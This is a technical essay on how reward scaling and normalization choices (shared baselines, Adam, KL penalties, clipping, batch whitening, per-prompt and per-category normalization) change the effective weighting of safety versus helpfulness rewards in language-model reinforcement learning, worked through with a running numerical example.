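Adding 10 to every safety score has no effect if each prompt has its own baseline, because the baseline also rises by 10. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the baseline that minimizes noise in the gradient. This baseline is an average of the prompt's rewards, weighted toward responses with a larger gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so it would also rise by 10.

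Some algorithms use one baseline for all prompts. REINFORCE++, for example, subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, and *BASIS* (2026) points out that this average may be a poor approximation for any particular prompt. In the running example, the category means are 0.8 and 3.0, so the shared baseline is 1.9. A good refusal that scores 0.95 then has an advantage of −0.95, and a dangerous answer that scores 0.1 has an advantage of −1.8. The update pushes down the probability of both. Over enough samples, the common part of these pushes cancels and the policy learns to favor the refusal, but a single batch may contain too few samples for this to happen.

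The shared baseline increases gradient noise proportionally more for the category with the smaller spread. If $L$ is constant, the noise variance is roughly proportional to the mean squared advantage. For harmful requests, the mean squared advantage is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ with a separate baseline for each prompt and $1.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.26$ with the shared one, so the developer would need about 126 times as many harmful requests to estimate their gradient equally precisely. For ordinary requests, it rises from 4.0 to 7.46, so the developer would need fewer than twice as many.

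### A common factor and the optimizer

Multiplying the scores in every category by 10 leaves the effective weights unchanged but makes the gradient 10 times as long. The effect on training depends on the *optimizer*, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the parameters by $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient, so multiplying the scores by 10 is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 10.

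Most developers use Adam or a close relative. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and makes a step of

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 10, so the factor cancels apart from the effect of $\delta$. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, described this property when they introduced the method, and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why such optimizers work well in reinforcement learning.

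The ratio between the categories' reward scales does not cancel, because Adam receives only the sum of their gradients. Suppose that, for one parameter, the safety gradient is +0.1 and the helpfulness gradient is −2.0. The sum is −1.9, and if the gradients stay constant, Adam moves the parameter by $-\eta$ at each step. Multiplying both gradients by 10 changes the sum to −19 and leaves the step at $-\eta$. Multiplying only the safety gradient by 40 changes the sum to +2.0, and the parameter moves in the opposite direction.

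Even a factor common to all the scores can matter under Adam when gradients are very small. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that the standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ across a language model's parameters was $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ in reinforcement learning, about 22 times smaller than in supervised training. A typical $\delta$ is $10^{-8}$. For a parameter with $\sqrt{v} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$, dividing all the scores by 100 would bring $\sqrt{v}$ below $\delta$ and shrink the step to about one sixth of its size.

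Adam also takes time to adjust when the scale changes during a run. Suppose the gradient is steady and then becomes 10 times as large. With the common settings, $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step and $v$ keeps 99.9%. Ten steps after the change, $m$ has grown almost sevenfold but $\sqrt{v}$ by only 41%, so the steps are nearly five times as long as before.

Developers may not always use Adam. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain SGD matched or outperformed AdamW, a common version of Adam, in many of their experiments with rule checks. On six mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% after training with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW. SGD needed a much larger learning rate, and a developer who switched to it would have to account for the scale of the scores when choosing that rate.

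### Scale weakens the KL penalty

The KL penalty provides another reference point for the scale of the scores. To find the policy that maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) treats each response's probability as a free variable, subject to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

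$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

where $\lambda$ enforces the condition on the sum. Solving for $\pi$ gives the optimum from the introduction. If the scores in category $k$ have a factor $c_k$, it becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{c_k\, r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Multiplying a category's scores by $c_k$ therefore has the same effect on this optimum as dividing $\beta$ by $c_k$ for that category alone.

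GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the effect is exponential. The optimal policy multiplies the starting ratio between two responses' probabilities by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward margin between them. In the running example, the margin was 0.2 between the two replies about a neighbour's lock and 4 between the two wedding toasts. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the safer reply over the other are multiplied by $e^{0.4} = 1.5$, and the odds of the better toast by $e^{8} = 2{,}981$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the factor for the safer reply to 55, but the penalty would then do almost nothing to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring toasts.

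When there is a KL penalty, multiplying all the scores by a common factor affects training, even under Adam. If the factor is 10 and $\beta$ stays fixed, the penalty becomes one tenth as strong relative to the scores. GRPO has a similar effect within each prompt because it divides the reward term by the standard deviation $s(x)$ but does not rescale the separate KL term. At any given moment, the penalty therefore acts like one with coefficient $\beta\,s(x)$ in the original units of the score. The *GoLongRL* runs omitted the penalty, so this problem did not arise.

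### Clipping and saturation change the weights during training

PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses, depends on the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the response. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. These limits don't depend on the advantage, so they stay the same when the scores get larger.

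On the first update after sampling, $\rho = 1$ and clipping has no effect. If the code makes several updates from the same batch, high-advantage responses reach the clipping limit sooner. Suppose that each update changes $\log \rho$ by 0.05 times the advantage and that the code makes eight updates. A token in an ordinary response with an advantage of 2.0 passes the limit after two updates and stops contributing, for a total push of 4.0. A token in a refusal with an advantage of 0.1 never reaches the limit and contributes 0.8. The ratio falls from 20 to 5, which would give safety an effective weight of one sixth instead of 1/21. The *GoLongRL* runs were strictly on-policy, with a fresh batch for every update, so clipping would not have changed the ratio there.

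The reward source also affects how often clipping occurs after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Feng and colleagues found more clipping with their routing system, RLAR, than with a single reward model. They attribute this to the shape of the score distributions. If most responses to a prompt have similar scores and one is exceptional, the small standard deviation gives it a very large advantage. When training *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues directly clipped the advantages to between −5 and 5 until their running estimates of each task's spread had settled.

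The spreads change as the policy learns. A safety classifier converts log-odds $\ell$ to a score $p = \sigma(\ell)$, whose slope is $p(1-p)$, so the spread of scores is roughly the spread in log-odds times the slope at the average score. If the spread in log-odds stays the same, the spread of scores shrinks as the average approaches 0 or 1. The following table applies this approximation to the running example, with the helpfulness spread fixed at 2.0.

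| Average safety score | Within-prompt spread | Effective weight of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.030 | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.156 | 7.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.100 | 4.8% |
| 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.6% |

As the policy becomes safer, the safety category loses most of its weight. This is partly reasonable because there is less left to improve, but it also leaves little pressure against changes that make the policy more helpful and slightly less safe. The category regains its weight if the average safety score falls back to 0.80, but if the average falls to 0.05, the classifier gives nearly every response a similarly low score and the pressure is weak again.

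Rule checks have a similar problem, because when all the responses in a group pass or all fail, each gets an advantage of zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calculates how much of the gradient's variance remains when rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely and independent of the response. With four responses per prompt, 87.5% remains, and with eight, 99.2%. The rest is lost to uniform groups. Uniform groups are much more common when the policy is nearly always right. At a success rate of 98%, about 85% of groups of eight would contain only passes.

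Hessel and colleagues found the same problem in games, where the size of an update depends on the scale and sparsity of the rewards and on how competent the agent is. They concluded that developers cannot determine the correct normalization before training starts. An effective weight of 1/21 therefore applies only at the start of the run.

### If the categories shared no parameters

The argument so far assumes that every category updates the same parameters. Suppose instead that separate halves of the network handled harmful and ordinary requests, with no shared parameters. Under SGD, the ratio of the scales would still affect how fast each half learned. With the spreads in the running example, the safety half would move about one-twentieth as fast as the other half and might learn little before the run ended. But the helpfulness scores could no longer move the safety parameters in the wrong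 direction.

Under Adam, even the difference in speed would largely disappear. Each parameter would receive gradients from only one category, so that category's scale would cancel just as a common factor does. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives this result for networks with a shared body and a separate output layer for each task, where a task's weight cancels in its own output layer but still affects the shared body. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that if each task has its own Adam optimizer, with separate running averages, multiplying that task's gradients by a constant has no effect on its updates.

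Language models generally use the same parameters for every category of prompt, so most developers cannot avoid the problem this way. However, sharing parameters does not guarantee a conflict. If a policy could choose the best response to every prompt independently, the same policy would maximize $\sum_k w_k J_k$ for any positive weights. The weights affect the final result when improving one category makes another worse, or when training stops before both have finished learning.

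A KL penalty makes scale matter even when the categories share no parameters. The safety half would then have its own optimum, but in the running example with $\beta = 0.5$, that optimum would multiply the odds of the safer reply by only 1.5. Adam cannot remove this effect, because the score and the penalty act on the same parameters and only the score has changed scale.

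## Normalizing scores across a whole batch or within each prompt

Dividing scores by a standard deviation can remove a difference in scale, depending on which scores are used to compute it. *Pooled whitening* subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores in a batch, whatever their source, so the ratio between two sources' scales stays the same. *Per-prompt normalization*, which GRPO uses, removes the difference in scale because it computes the mean and standard deviation from only the responses to one prompt.

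### Llama 2's combined reward

Touvron and colleagues used whitening when they trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. They had tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. On a tagged prompt, the reward came from the safety model's score $R_s$. On any other prompt, it came from the helpfulness model's score $R_h$, unless the safety model gave the response less than 0.15:

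$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These scores lie between 0 and 1. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it (recall). The threshold was a backup for the tags and could not have replaced them.

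The developers then converted the combined score to log-odds, whitened it and subtracted the KL penalty:

$$\tilde R_c = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c)\big), \qquad R = \tilde R_c - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The logit recovers the reward models' original outputs by reversing the sigmoid that had squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1. Touvron and colleagues wrote that whitening made training more stable and balanced the reward properly with the KL penalty. The KL coefficient $\beta$ means little without a unit for the scores. Whitening sets the overall spread of the scores to 1, so the values of $\beta$ they used (0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones) had a more consistent effect as the scores changed.

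Neither reason concerns the balance between safety and helpfulness. Llama 2 may have needed less correction than the running example because both of its sources were reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, with similar losses that included a margin term. But whitening could not have corrected any remaining difference in scale.

The threshold is applied to each response's safety score, so two responses to the same prompt can get their rewards from different models. Suppose one response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, which is below the threshold. Its reward before whitening is $\mathrm{logit}(0.14) = -1.82$. Another response is safe but unhelpful, with a helpfulness score of 0.10, so its reward is $\mathrm{logit}(0.10) = -2.20$. The response that the safety model flagged gets the higher reward, and whitening preserves that order.

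### Why pooled whitening keeps the imbalance

Whitening applies the same linear formula to every score in the batch:

$$r' = \frac{r - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

In the running example, the pooled mean $\mu_B$ is 1.9, and each category's mean is 1.1 away from it. The pooled variance is the average variance within the two categories plus the variance of the category means:

$$\sigma_B^2 = \frac{(0.1^2 + 0.2^2) + (2.0^2 + 1.5^2)}{2} + 1.1^2 = 3.15 + 1.21 = 4.36$$

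The pooled standard deviation is therefore 2.09. Dividing by it turns the within-prompt spreads of 0.1 and 2.0 into 0.048 and 0.96. Their ratio is still 20 to 1, and the estimated effective weight of safety is still 1/21.

The mix of prompts in the batch affects $\sigma_B$ but not this ratio. If 90% of the prompts were harmful requests, $\sigma_B$ would fall to 1.05 and the spreads would become 0.095 for safety and 1.90 for helpfulness. All the advantages would double, which would weaken the KL penalty relative to the scores, but the spread within a helpfulness prompt would still be 20 times the spread within a safety prompt.

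Whitening also moves the category means to about −0.53 and +0.53. For harmful requests, this offset is 11 times the within-prompt spread. If the code used the whitened scores directly as advantages, the offset would add noise to the gradient, as any baseline shared by all prompts does.

A separate baseline for each prompt, such as PPO's value function or the group's mean, removes the offset but does not change the 20-to-1 ratio.

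### Systems that normalize over the batch

Normalizing rewards across the whole batch remains common. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on school mathematics and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects. They whitened the rewards over each batch and then subtracted a KL penalty, in the same order as Llama 2. When all the rewards in a batch were equal, they set the normalized rewards to zero to avoid dividing by zero. All their rewards lay between 0 and 1, and in the main method a single verifier model produced them for every subject, so less mismatch could remain after whitening.

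Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) are the best-known advocates of batch normalization. The basic version of their algorithm, *REINFORCE++*, whitens the advantages over the whole batch and can work with one response per prompt. A second version samples several responses per prompt, subtracts each prompt's mean and then normalizes over the batch. In the running example, the second version removes the offset between the categories but leaves the ratio of their spreads at 20 to 1. The standard deviation after subtracting the means is $\sqrt{(0.1^2 + 2.0^2)/2} = 1.42$, so the spreads become 0.071 and 1.41.

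Hu and colleagues say that subtracting the group mean makes training robust to different reward scales, such as 0 and 1 or −1 and 1. This works if every prompt in the batch uses the same scale, because switching from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles both the mean-subtracted scores and the batch standard deviation that divides them. If mathematics prompts used 0 and 1 while coding prompts used −1 and 1, the coding advantages would still be twice as large as the mathematics advantages at the same pass rate.

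Hu and colleagues list the later systems LitePPO, ScaleRL and DLER as independent support for batch normalization. In ScaleRL, a set of experiments that used 16,000 GPU-hours, batch normalization did slightly better than per-prompt normalization in efficiency and final performance. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes how the reasoning model Magistral normalizes within the group and then over the batch. The survey also includes GDPO, which *MemCalib* (2026) describes as normalizing each of several rewards separately before adding them.

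*REINFORCE++* gives some evidence that normalizing across the batch generalizes better. After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO scored 95.0% on those problems and 0.0% on the following year's competition, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. In a larger test in which a model used Python to solve mathematics problems, the version of REINFORCE++ with group means averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO. On general chat the two methods were practically tied, at 46.7 for REINFORCE++ and 46.8 for GRPO. The chat experiment used one reward model throughout and the mathematics experiments used rule checks, so these results do not show how either method handles a mixture of reward sources.

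### Why per-prompt normalization removes scale

Suppose one source scores the whole group of responses to a prompt, and a developer multiplies its scores by a positive constant $a$ and adds a constant $b$. The group's mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The advantages are the same as before. The constants can differ from prompt to prompt, so per-prompt normalization also removes the arbitrary amount $C(x)$ that a reward model may add to every score on a prompt. In the running example, two replies about a neighbour's lock scored 0.7 and 0.9, and two wedding toasts scored 1 and 5. Per-prompt normalization gives both pairs advantages of −1 and 1.

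The following table compares the methods on the running example, assuming groups large enough to estimate the spreads accurately.

| Method | Mean, safety | Mean, helpfulness | Within-prompt spread, safety | Within-prompt spread, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Pooled whitening | −0.53 | 0.53 | 0.048 | 0.96 |
| Group mean, then batch standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 0.071 | 1.41 |
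| Per-prompt normalization | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to make recommendations, compares the two methods by the sum of each group's squared advantages. This sum is proportional to the group's share of the reward variance when advantages are divided by a batch-wide standard deviation, but it is $G - 1$ for every group of $G$ responses whose scores are not all equal when they are divided by the group's own standard deviation. In the running example, the safety category would account for 0.25% of the total with batch-wide normalization and half of it with per-group normalization. The 0.25% is smaller than safety's effective weight of 1/21 because squaring turns a ratio of 20 into one of 400.

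Implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails when the scores' spread is about as small as $\epsilon$. It also fails when different sources score responses in the same group, as they would under Llama 2's threshold, because dividing all the group's scores by one number cannot put two sources on the same scale.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *PromptRL* by tagging each training prompt with exactly one reward and normalizing scores only within that reward. They trained an image generator with three rewards: GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement; a text-recognition score for legible writing; and PickScore, a model of human preferences. The scales differed so much that adding the rewards together would have required tuning the coefficients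 by hand.

A single model trained this way scored 0.93 on GenEval, 0.96 on text and 23.94 on PickScore. Three models, each trained on one of these rewards, scored 0.97, 0.98 and 24.05 respectively. The single model came close to these scores without any tuning of coefficients. The comparison did not include a model trained on a weighted sum, so it does not show whether tagging works better than careful tuning. Developers who use tagging also still have to choose weights, because once the scales have cancelled, the number of prompts with each tag affects how much each reward counts.

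Equal advantages do not guarantee equal gradients: the large differences that Wu and colleagues measured between tasks occurred under per-prompt normalization.

### Pass rates still affect the weights

Rule checks show what per-prompt normalization leaves unequal. If the policy passes a check with probability $p$, dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, gives these advantages in a large group:

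$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At $p = 0.95$, each pass has an advantage of 0.23 and each failure has one of −4.36. Weighting the absolute values by how often passes and failures occur gives a mean absolute advantage of

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 1.0 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.44 at $p = 0.95$, so a category where the policy usually succeeds still gets a weaker training signal than one where it succeeds half the time.

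Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact version for a finite group. If $k$ of $G$ responses pass, let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the passing and failing responses. The prompt's contribution to the gradient on the first update after sampling is then

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

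The difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is the direction that makes passing responses more likely than failing ones. GRPO divides the scores by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which leaves this difference multiplied by $\sigma$. Without the division, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, going from four passes to seven lowers the multiplier from 0.50 to 0.33 with the division and from 0.25 to 0.11 without it. The division therefore reduces the ratio between the two groups' multipliers from 2.3 to 1.5.

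Dividing by the standard deviation therefore favours very easy and very hard prompts compared with training on the raw scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this "question-level difficulty bias". For large groups, the gradient on one prompt is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

GRPO thus raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average pass rate. A one-point increase in pass rate counts 2.3 times as much at 95% as at 50%. A prompt at 95% still gets a smaller update than one at 50%, because its pass rate is less sensitive to the parameters.

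Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had tried 64 times each. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the limit of large groups, extreme problems would account for 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

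The shift is smaller in small groups because extreme prompts often produce uniform groups (all passes or all failures), which contribute nothing. A group is uniform with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On Big-Math problems, 44% of groups of eight would be uniform, and even with groups of 64, 17% would be. In 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and for most of these, larger groups would still usually be uniform.

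Uniform groups also change the balance between categories. Suppose half the prompts use a rule check, which leaves 44% of their groups uniform, and the other half use a reward model whose scores almost never tie. The rule-check category then makes up $0.56/(0.56 + 1) = 36\%$ of the groups that affect the gradient, not 50%. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. If the replacements come from the whole mixture, the share stays at 36%. To restore it to 50%, the developer would have to draw each replacement from the same category as the discarded prompt.

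### Near-ties and noise

When scores are almost equal rather than exactly equal, per-prompt normalization magnifies the small differences between them. If a judge gives seven of eight essays 0.80 and the other 0.81, the higher-scoring essay gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that a group with seven wrong answers and one correct answer has the same advantages. Batch normalization would keep the essay's advantage small, in proportion to the spread of scores in its group.

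Hu and colleagues warn that the advantage can "explode" when the scores in a group are nearly equal. It can become very large relative to the differences in score, but it has a limit. If the standard deviation is computed by dividing the sum of squared deviations by $G - 1$, the squared advantages in a group of $G$ responses add up to $G - 1$, and no advantage in a group of eight can exceed about 2.47. Normalization does harm here by giving trivial differences in score the same weight as important ones.

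This matters for the safety category late in training, when most responses are refusals. Without per-prompt normalization, safety's estimated effective weight in the running example fell to 0.6% once the average score reached 0.98. Normalizing within each prompt keeps the category at full weight, but may reward slight differences in wording between two acceptable refusals. Two refusals scoring 0.975 and 0.985 get the same advantages as a dangerous answer scoring 0.10 and a refusal scoring 0.95.

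*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem by treating each reward as the response's true value plus noise, as in the definition of reliability. When the true values in a group are close together, noise makes up most of the variance in the scores.

Dividing scores by their group's standard deviation gives every group a variance of 1, however much of that variance is noise. Suppose the noise in a helpfulness model has a standard deviation of 0.5. On a prompt where the true values have a standard deviation of 2.0, noise makes up 6% of the variance. On a prompt where they have a standard deviation of 0.1, it makes up 96%. Per-prompt normalization gives both groups the same influence. Without the division, the second, mostly random group would have less influence because its scores have about a quarter of the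 spread of the first's.

Li and colleagues tested this while developing DARLING, a method that rewards responses for being good and different from one another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a single Bradley–Terry reward model. The table compares runs with and without division by the group's standard deviation. The first two measures are win rates with GPT-4o as the judge, and the last is the number of distinct answers to the same question.

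| Measure | GRPO, with division | GRPO, without division | DARLING, with division | DARLING, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% | 51.6% | 55.2% |
| ArenaHard 2.0, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Distinct answers | 2.08 | 2.28 | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Dropping the division improved every measure except creative writing under DARLING, where the win rate fell by 0.9 points. The 7.0-point gain for ordinary GRPO is somewhat uncertain because the uncertainty intervals for the two win rates overlap slightly. Still, the overall pattern fits the noise argument.

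*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of fine-grained reward. The researchers were concerned that division would treat a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 much like one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. They instead subtracted the group mean and multiplied by 6 in every group, which gives these two groups top advantages of 3 and 0.3. Rewards rose faster and peaked higher than with standard normalization.

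Pass-or-fail rewards seem to be much less sensitive to the choice. Li and colleagues found that it had little effect on mathematics problems with exact checks. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives a reason. In a group of up to 16 responses with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weights of two such groups by a factor of about two at most. In nearly all of the paper's comparisons, mean scores with and without this division differed by no more than 0.003. The exception was a simulated pendulum task, where the version with division did worse. Rewards in the control tasks could take more than two values, and from some starting positions they barely varied.

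*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Dropping both the division and GRPO's adjustment for response length gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for a standard run. The paper treats this gap as within the normal variation between runs, but 80 training steps may have been too few to reveal a slower effect.

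### What happens without the division

Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division in Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which uses the simpler advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

They argue that the policy gradient for the average reward contains no standard deviation. Subtracting a baseline leaves that gradient unchanged on average, but dividing by a number that differs between prompts changes the objective. The group mean is a slightly unusual baseline because it includes the response's own score, but subtracting it is equivalent to subtracting the average score of the other responses, then multiplying by $(G-1)/G$. This factor is the same for every prompt, so it only rescales the learning rate.

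Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length, which had weakened the penalty on long incorrect answers. In experiments with checks that score 0 or 1, Dr. GRPO kept incorrect responses much shorter than GRPO did. That result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by standard deviation, since both divisions were removed together.

With several reward sources, removing the standard deviation brings back the original mismatch. The advantages in the running example have spreads of 0.1 and 2.0 again, and safety's effective weight returns to 1/21. Dr. GRPO is unbiased in the sense that it follows the gradient of the average raw score. If every score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that average is the policy's accuracy, which is a sensible target. If half the scores come from a safety classifier and half from a helpfulness reward model, the average depends on each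 source's units, so the gradient weights the two sources in a way nobody chose. The fixed factor of 6 in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* would not fix the mismatch, because it multiplies both spreads equally.

Dividing by the standard deviation may also help when all the rewards are on the same scale. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division acts as an adaptive step size. An optimizer can take longer steps where the gradient changes slowly. For 0-or-1 rewards and a simplified policy, they prove that the rate at which a prompt's gradient changes is at most a constant times the reward variance, $p(1-p)$. Prompts whose rewards vary little can therefore tolerate the longer steps that the division produces. Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better guaranteed convergence rate than the unnormalized method if the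 average within-prompt standard deviation during training is below 0.4.

One of these assumptions is that different prompts' gradients are orthogonal, so that improving the model's answers to one prompt does not interfere with its answers to another. The researchers found that this was nearly true for the mathematics problems they trained on. But weights between categories matter most when improving one category makes another worse, and the proof excludes that case. In their experiments, per-prompt normalization beat both batch normalization and no normalization for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, the three were statistically indistinguishable.

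Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but samples each prompt in proportion to its standard deviation. This keeps the expected update aligned with the gradient of the average raw score. With mixed sources, this sampling would bring back the imbalance. In the running example, the algorithm would draw about 20 ordinary requests for every harmful one.

Both problems arise because dividing by the standard deviation has two effects. It puts scores from different sources in a common unit, which is useful, but it also erases real differences between prompts that share a source. A developer could separate these effects by dividing the scores for every prompt in a category by the same number, as EMA-GRPO, the algorithm behind *OneThinker*, does for each task.

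## Normalizing within each category

*Per-category normalization* divides the scores for every prompt in a category by the same number. In versions that build on GRPO, the code first subtracts each prompt's own average, so a response in category $k$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ measures how widely the category's scores spread. Like GRPO, the method cancels each source's units, but it keeps the differences between prompts that share a source. Suppose $\sigma_k$ is 0.1 for the safety category. Two refusals that score 0.975 and 0.985 get advantages of −0.05 and 0.05, while a dangerous answer that scores 0.10 and a refusal that scores 0.95 get −4.25 and 4.25. GRPO would give both pairs −1 and 1.

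Dividing by $\sigma_k$ has the same effect as multiplying the category's scores by $1/\sigma_k$, so at any given moment the policy follows the gradient of

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\, J_k(\theta)$$

Within a category, this is the gradient of the average raw score, which Liu and colleagues wanted Dr. GRPO to follow. Between categories, the divisors determine how much a gain in one counts relative to a gain in another. If they are 0.1 for safety and 2.0 for helpfulness in the running example, a gain of 0.1 in the average safety score counts as much as a gain of 2.0 in the average helpfulness score.

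The divisors also even out the effect of a separate KL penalty across categories. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no normalization, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the safer reply about a neighbour's lock by 1.5 and the odds of the better wedding toast by 2,981. With normalization, both factors are $e^{4} \approx 55$.

Normalizing within each category works only if the categories match the reward sources. If one category mixed exact-match checks with partial-credit scores, both would share a divisor and the mismatch between them would remain.

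### Which standard deviation to use

The divisor could be the total standard deviation of all the category's scores, which includes differences between prompts, or $S_k$, the root mean square of its within-prompt spreads. The choice affects the running example as follows:

| Divisor | Safety divisor | Helpfulness divisor | Safety spread afterwards | Helpfulness spread afterwards | Effective weight of safety |
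|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.10 | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Total standard deviation | 0.224 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Root mean square of within-prompt spreads | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Dividing each category's scores by their total standard deviation reduces the ratio of within-prompt spreads from 20:1 to 1.8:1. The remaining gap comes from differences between prompts, not from the sources' units. These differences make up 80% of the variance in safety scores but only 36% in helpfulness scores, so the total standard deviation overstates the within-prompt spread more for safety.

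The same distortion can occur with rule checks. Suppose the policy passes half the prompts in one category 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, while in a second category it passes every prompt 50% of the time. The total standard deviation is 0.5 in both categories. After dividing rewards by 0.5, the within-prompt standard deviation is 0.44 in the first category and 1 in the second.

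The total spread is also a poor divisor for a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, because the comparisons don't determine the model's between-prompt spread. If a retrained helpfulness model kept the same margins and fitted the annotators' choices equally well, but had a between-prompt spread of 4.0 instead of 1.5, the total would rise from 2.5 to 4.5. The within-prompt helpfulness spread after division would then fall from 0.80 to 0.45.

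*GoLongRL* normalizes with $S_k$, computed over the category's prompts in the current batch. This choice follows from the estimate that a category's gradient grows with $S_k$. The developers call this task-level mean normalization and tested it on nine types of long-document task, each with its own scoring rule. They measured how much the mean absolute advantage varied across tasks, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO and 0.18 for task-level mean normalization.

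Part of this improvement follows from the arithmetic. Dividing by the root mean square of the spreads gives every task the same root mean square advantage, provided the divisor and the advantages come from the same responses. The mean absolute advantage can still differ because it also depends on the shape of the scores. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) points out that methods of this kind only shift and scale the scores, so any long tail remains, and proposes a rank-based transform instead.

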